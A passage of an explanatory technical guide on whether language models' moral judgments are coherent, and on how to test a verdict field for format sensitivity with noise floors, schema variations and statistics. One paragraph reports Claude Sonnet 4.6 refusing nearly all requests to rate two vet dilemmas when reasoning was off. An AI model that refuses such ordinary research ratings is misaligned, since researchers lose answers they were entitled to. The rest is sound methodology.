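A model with a stable moral evaluation should at least make consistent choices when the format stays the same. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested whether models' choices were transitive. For example, if a model judges a betrayal worse than an insult, and an insult worse than a sacrilege, it should also judge the betrayal worse than the sacrilege.

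Five models compared short descriptions of wrongs. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, which gave 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions that differed in severity and presented each pair in both orders, for a total of 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They read each choice from the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", before any reasoning.

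In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), a single ranking matched the option the model favoured in every pair. Coin tosses would have produced such a ranking in only about one set in 400, so the model's choices were far from random. But only 8 sets (13%) had such a ranking when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong in every pair with a probability of at least 90%.

Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven wrongs in one order and second-least bad in the other.

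Position bias could create a ranking. Suppose a prompt compares wrongs in pairs and always lists them in the same order, with physical harm first, then unfairness, and so on. A model that always picked the first option would produce a transitive ranking, and the opposite ranking if the order were reversed.

The models looked much more coherent when the researchers averaged each pair's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then fitted a single ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, that ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Huang's stance is also an average, but it combines different forms of one dilemma, whereas this average also combined different stories. Huang also reports how much the forms disagreed, which an average alone would not show.

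### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when one option improves. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep one to a mild one. Models compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose the statement less often as it becomes more desirable.

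On average, 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed, and the 16 configurations ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models picked the better of two versions of the same statement 97.3% of the time, but they failed to carry that ordering over to comparisons with something else.

The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence. In most sequences, the models chose better versions more often overall. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest, and made more difference than size did. But it lowered the rate for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

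Passing wouldn't rule out a format effect either. Half of the 20 comparisons listed the ladder's statement first and half listed it second, so a model that always answered "A" would choose every version half the time. Because its rate would never fall, it would pass every sequence. Only the direct comparisons between versions would reveal this bias. Also, most of the statements concerned politics, economics and personal finances rather than whether someone had acted wrongly.

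### Several rankings in one model

A model could also hold several coherent rankings and draw on a different one each time. Suppose it uses these three equally often, each listed from worst to least bad:

- lie, theft, broken promise
- theft, broken promise, lie
- broken promise, lie, theft

The model would make each of these judgments two times out of three: the lie is worse than the theft, the theft is worse than the broken promise, and the broken promise is worse than the lie. Each ranking is coherent, but the combined choices form a cycle, as votes can in an election with three candidates.

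*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. The models returned their choices as structured output, so this is the closest of the three coherence studies to a judgment field. One task, based on the Moral Machine, asked which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

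Contradictions like this were too frequent to be random noise around one ranking, even when the wording and order of the prompt stayed the same. A statistical model with several rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. On the moral task, it needed effectively one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, between two and three for human participants, and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

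This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek-R1 has five moral outlooks, because it also needed about three rankings to compare the populations of American cities, with Denver third in some and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues interpret the extra rankings as plural values in moral tasks and as structured confusion in factual ones, but their method can't distinguish the two. They also acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like extra rankings.

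The transitivity study's result seems to conflict with that of Chawla and colleagues, because only 22% of its sets fitted a mixture of rankings. But that study's test required an exact fit, while Chawla and colleagues tested which of two imperfect descriptions predicted better. If a model switches between rankings, its average stance on the nurse may not describe any of them.

### Why coherence in one format is not enough

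A language model can be coherent within each of two formats and still give different verdicts in them. In the logistic model, a higher stance means a higher probability of endorsement in both formats. The answers in each format would therefore rank the cases in the same order and pass a test of transitivity. But with m = 0.2, the majority verdicts would be opposite on every case with a stance between −0.2 and 0.2.

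Suppose a model ranks three lies from worst to least bad: a fraud, the nurse's lie, and a compliment about an ugly scarf. Under one field name it might call the first two wrong, and under another only the fraud. Both sets of verdicts are consistent with the ranking. They differ in how bad a lie must be to count as wrong.

Models can also consistently give one answer in one format and a different answer in another, as Parikh found with chat and JSON. A researcher who tested only one format would see what looked like a firm preference.

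## How to test a judgment field for format sensitivity

A test for format sensitivity gives a model the same cases in several formats and counts the verdicts that differ. It compares that count with the number that differ when the same prompts are rerun unchanged. The hard parts are keeping everything except the format fixed and ruling out faults that look like format effects.

### Choosing the cases

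Each case should be written once and pasted unchanged into every prompt. In the Reddit study, a new closing line shifted three models' judgments against the man who made the tea, so even light editing between formats would spoil the comparison.

Sending each case in its own request is safer, because a model that can see its earlier verdicts may stick to them. Grouping questions also changed answers in *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which had models predict how Americans feel about various social groups. When Llama 3.3 70B received all the questions in one prompt, its predictions for subgroups of respondents were about 8% closer to the real answers than when it received each question separately. For a product that sends ten posts per request, batch size is therefore another factor to test.

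About half of the cases should be contested, because a format changes a verdict mainly when the model is nearly undecided. The other half should be clear-cut, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. If verdicts flip on those, either the format has caused a mistake or the program has parsed the reply incorrectly.

A test should select contested cases by how much people disagree about them, not by the model's verdicts in one of the runs being compared. Selecting by verdict may have biased the Reddit study's results, because verdicts reached by chance tend to reverse on the next run.

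### What to vary

The table lists eight factors, with the nurse's case as the example.

| Factor | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Format request | Give a one-word verdict | Give the same verdict in JSON |
| Enforcement | JSON request only | Same prompt, schema enforced |
| Field order | Verdict, then explanation | Explanation, then verdict |
| Field name and polarity | "is_wrong" | "is_acceptable" |
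| Labels | A = wrong, B = not wrong | B = wrong, A = not wrong |
| Option order | "wrong" listed first | "wrong" listed last |
| Abstain value | None | "no_verdict" allowed |
| Numeric scale | 0 to 10, 10 is worst | 0 to 10, 10 is best |

A test for format sensitivity starts from one baseline format and changes one row at a time. Before comparing answers, the tester converts them to a common meaning, so that "true" under "is_wrong" counts as the same verdict as "false" under "is_acceptable". When the new version adds an abstain value, the tester counts moves from "wrong" to "no_verdict" separately from moves from "wrong" to "not wrong", because only the move to "not wrong" reverses the verdict.

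The number of points on a scale matters as well as its direction. Kreutner and colleagues report that 67% of the models in an earlier experiment chose the middle category significantly more often on a five-point scale, and 89% did so on an eleven-point scale. Scoring severity from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 10 removes the middle value.

Kreutner and colleagues describe an open-source tool that automates much of this for questionnaires. It can reverse the options, change their labels, remove the "don't know" option and add or remove a midpoint. It can also collect answers in JSON or as free text to be classified in a second step. In their survey experiments with older models, 50% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were fully robust to reversing the options, and 73% to removing "don't know".

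Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a second factor. Suppose the model labels the nurse-like cases "wrong" 50% of the time in the baseline format, 58% with the explanation first, and 54% with the options reversed (invented numbers). If the two changes acted independently, making both should give about 62%. If the rate is 50%, the effect of field order depends on the order of the options, and a single figure can't summarize it.

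Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*, used full factorial experiments, which test every combination of the factors. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Brucks and Toubia varied order, labels and framing, found that prompt structure created artifacts, and recommended aggregating over several structures. A full factorial experiment on eight factors with two versions each needs 256 formats. Testing the baseline and the eight single changes needs only nine, and testing every pair of changes adds at most 28.

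Crossing polarity with option order is the most useful, because the four resulting formats separate a model's bias towards a word from its bias towards a position. Crossing labels with option order is a good second choice, because a model's position bias can reverse when the labels change.

### Measuring the noise

A tester should run every format at least twice, not just the baseline, because other formats may be noisier. The runs should use the same temperature and reasoning settings that the field will have in use.

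This step is still necessary at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models compare each pair of answers ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and within that group two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

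Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published results. Two runs over 200 cases can estimate an average noise floor, but they give little information about any one case. Even after five identical verdicts on the nurse case, the chance that the next run gives a different one could be as high as roughly 45%.

Caching can make the noise floor look too low. If a provider stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, the two runs will match. A prompt in another format won't match the stored one, so its verdict can still differ, and the format will seem to have a larger effect than it does. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so he treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Testers should turn caching off where the provider allows it.

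### Adding prose answers

The prose condition should keep the case and the request for a judgment, and remove only the instructions about layout. Otherwise the test will repeat the problem with the Reddit study's bare posts, where the models no longer had instructions to judge anyone.

Two judge models from different families should then code each reply as "wrong", "not wrong" or "no clear verdict", without seeing the JSON answer. The results should keep the third category, since Huang's two judges disagreed only about whether a reply took a side. In Huang's comparison on 120 deliberately difficult replies, a human reader agreed with one judge 87.9% of the time and with the other 78.3%, and nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply took a side. A person should therefore read the replies on which the judges differ.

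The test also needs two prose answers to each prompt, because a model's free answers vary between runs. A difference between JSON and prose is little evidence of format sensitivity if two prose answers differ just as often.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher tests 200 cases under two schemas that differ only in field order. Each schema permits "wrong" and "not wrong". Rerunning either schema flips 12 verdicts. Switching from the first schema to the second flips 40, with 31 changing from "not wrong" to "wrong" and 9 changing the other way.

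The noise floor is 12/200 (6%) and the flip rate is 40/200 (20%), so the excess over noise is 14 percentage points. Treating the two counts as independent gives a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the excess is clearly above zero.

To see what the 14 points measure, let a be the chance that a case gets "wrong" under the first schema, and b the chance under the second. Two runs of the first schema differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of the second with probability 2b(1 − b). One run of each differs with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves

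a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] = (a − b)²

The excess is therefore the average squared change in the chance of a "wrong" verdict. It would be 14 points if the format completely reversed the verdict in 28 of the 200 cases, or if it shifted the chance by about 84 percentage points in 40 cases, with no effect on the rest. The researcher would need more runs per case to tell these two possibilities apart.

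Because of the squaring, moderate changes add little to the excess, so a small excess in a test with few runs is weak evidence that the format doesn't matter.

McNemar's test shows whether the flips favour one direction:

χ² = (31 − 9)² / (31 + 9) = 484 / 40 = 12.1

If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a value as high as 12.1 would occur about once in 2,000 tests. The usual threshold for significance is 3.84. A researcher who tests all eight factors should set a higher one, because eight independent tests at the usual threshold have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% error rate by eight raises the threshold to about 7.5, which is still below 12.1.

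If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but the excess over noise would still be 14 points, so the researcher should report both.

In this example, a reader may conclude that field order changes this model's verdicts on these cases and that the second order produces harsher ones. If the first schema returned "wrong" for 90 cases, the second returned it for 112, so the share of "wrong" verdicts rises from 45% to 56%. The researcher should report either both percentages or their average and range, along with the 6% noise floor.

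The second schema isn't necessarily too harsh, since the first could be too lenient. The reader also can't tell from the counts which of the 40 flips the format caused, because some would have happened on a rerun. The 14-point difference also depends on the mix of cases. If 37 of the 40 flips came from the 100 contested cases, the flip rate would be 37% for those and 3% for the clear-cut ones. In that case, the researcher should report the two groups separately.

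### Unreadable and incomplete replies

Recording unreadable replies as verdicts may create false flips. Suppose a program cannot find a verdict in 48 of 200 replies (24%) in one format and records them as "not wrong". If the other format returns "wrong" for half of those cases, 24 of the 200 verdicts (12%) will seem to flip, even if the model's judgment never changed. That 12% is nearly as large as the whole effect in the worked example.

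In an early version of Ayyagari's experiment, the judges gave their verdicts in ordinary text, and the program failed to read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts but almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Many of Gemini's replies hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict at the end. Ayyagari attributes this to loops of repeated text, made more likely by the very small reasoning budget of 128 tokens, and expects a normal budget to remove most of the failures.

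Enforcing a schema, while keeping the explanation before the verdict, reduced the failures to almost none. In the full experiment, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. This is a substantial benefit, because a missing verdict can damage a measurement more than a modest format effect. But a loop inside a JSON explanation would also have hit the token limit, so Ayyagari suspects that the schema steered the model away from looping as well as making the verdict easier to read. Enforcement can therefore change what a model writes, even when its main purpose is to fix the layout.

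A tester should record unreadable replies as a separate outcome, log whether each reply ended normally or hit the length limit, and compare failure rates between formats. Ayyagari's procedure stopped a rerun if more than 1% of its verdicts were unreadable, and the same threshold is sensible for a format test.

Some models cannot produce the requested format consistently. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) asked 37 older models for verdicts in four formats, using 15 entries about harm to a brand. Most models above the smallest sizes could include a valid JSON object somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned nothing but JSON. Seven models, almost all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, fell short of the 90% rate of valid JSON needed for the next stage.

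Gemini 1.5 Pro also had trouble, omitting closing brackets or adding spaces inside field names and verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber didn't want to lose such a capable model, so they made their parser more tolerant. That is reasonable if the same parser handles every model and format, but loosening it for only one condition makes the failure rates no longer comparable. Removing the models that fail limits the result to models that handle JSON well.

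### Scoring rules that misread answers

Even a readable reply can receive the wrong score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in twelve prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on a science test by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model read its replies and compared them with the right answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

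The cruder probability scoring also made the ranking of the four open models less consistent across templates. The average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 with probability scoring and 0.92 with the judge. But for mathematics, a fixed rule that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring, but the template may still affect individual answers. When people marked the replies to a sample of questions in their study, 73% of the questions had the same result under all twelve templates, and the rest changed between right and wrong at least once.

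The judge in that study could compare each reply with a known answer, but in a moral test it can only code what the reply asserts. The simplest way to check its coding is for a person to read the flipped cases, 80 replies in the worked example, before anyone attributes the flips to the format. If a reply to "Do you not agree?" begins with "yes" but then condemns the nurse, the scoring rule is at fault.

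### Models that change between runs

Hosted models can change while keeping the same name. If a tester runs one format in June and another in August, a change in the model between the runs will look like an effect of the format.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that Anthropic's documentation describes the identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a fixed snapshot. But between Huang's rounds of data collection, the model began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet, and its position effect shrank. Refusals also depended on the reasoning setting. In data Huang collected during the same period, the model refused nearly all of the 480 requests to rate the vet dilemmas when reasoning was off, and none when it had a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens.

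Software between the tester and the model can have a similar effect. Some command-line programs add their own instructions or descriptions of tools to each request. Huang collected ratings from Gemini 3 Flash through such a program and then through the provider's direct interface. The model's stance on a dilemma differed between the two by 0.335 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a similar comparison for a smaller Gemini model, the average difference was only 0.055.

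Mixing the formats in random order, instead of finishing one before starting the next, guards against these changes because any change in the model will then affect all the formats about equally. It also helps to record the date, the model version the provider reports and the complete text sent, and to rerun the baseline at the end. If the last baseline differs from the first by more than the noise floor, the model or the software probably changed during the test.

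### The cheapest adequate test

A benchmark author needs to know whether the headline score and the ranking of models depend on the format. For a two-verdict field, a reasonable minimum is five formats. Four combine each polarity with each option order, and the fifth changes the position of the explanation in one of them. Running 200 cases twice in each format takes 2,000 calls per model. Collecting one prose answer per case and coding each answer twice adds 600 calls. The prose answers give only a rough check, because a single answer per case provides no noise floor.

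Any money for more calls is better spent on more formats than on more reruns, because most of the variation in Huang's ratings came from the format. The published results should include the average score, the scores from the lowest and highest formats, the share of abstentions, and the ranking under each format. Close ranks may still be meaningless if the benchmark has too few prompts. This was the main reason that four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable in Ayyagari's tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

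Someone running a deployed pipeline has one model and one schema, and needs to know how many decisions would change under another equally reasonable schema. For a first check, 200 logged cases are enough if they include a larger share of cases near the threshold for action. They can run each case twice in the production format, twice with the options reversed, and twice with the explanation moved, for 1,200 calls. If the field is true/false, they can reverse its polarity instead of the option order. Prose answers matter less unless the product also shows users a written judgment.

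The operator should also keep 100 of these cases as a fixed set and rerun them every week and whenever the model, provider or decoding software changes. With a noise floor of 6%, about six verdicts should differ from the previous run by chance. Twelve or more would differ by chance only about 2% of the time, so that many differences would justify repeating the full test.

For decisions with serious consequences, the pipeline can collect each verdict in two opposite formats and send disagreements to a person. This doubles the number of calls, but it catches many of the cases where the format determines the verdict, without anyone having to decide which format is right.
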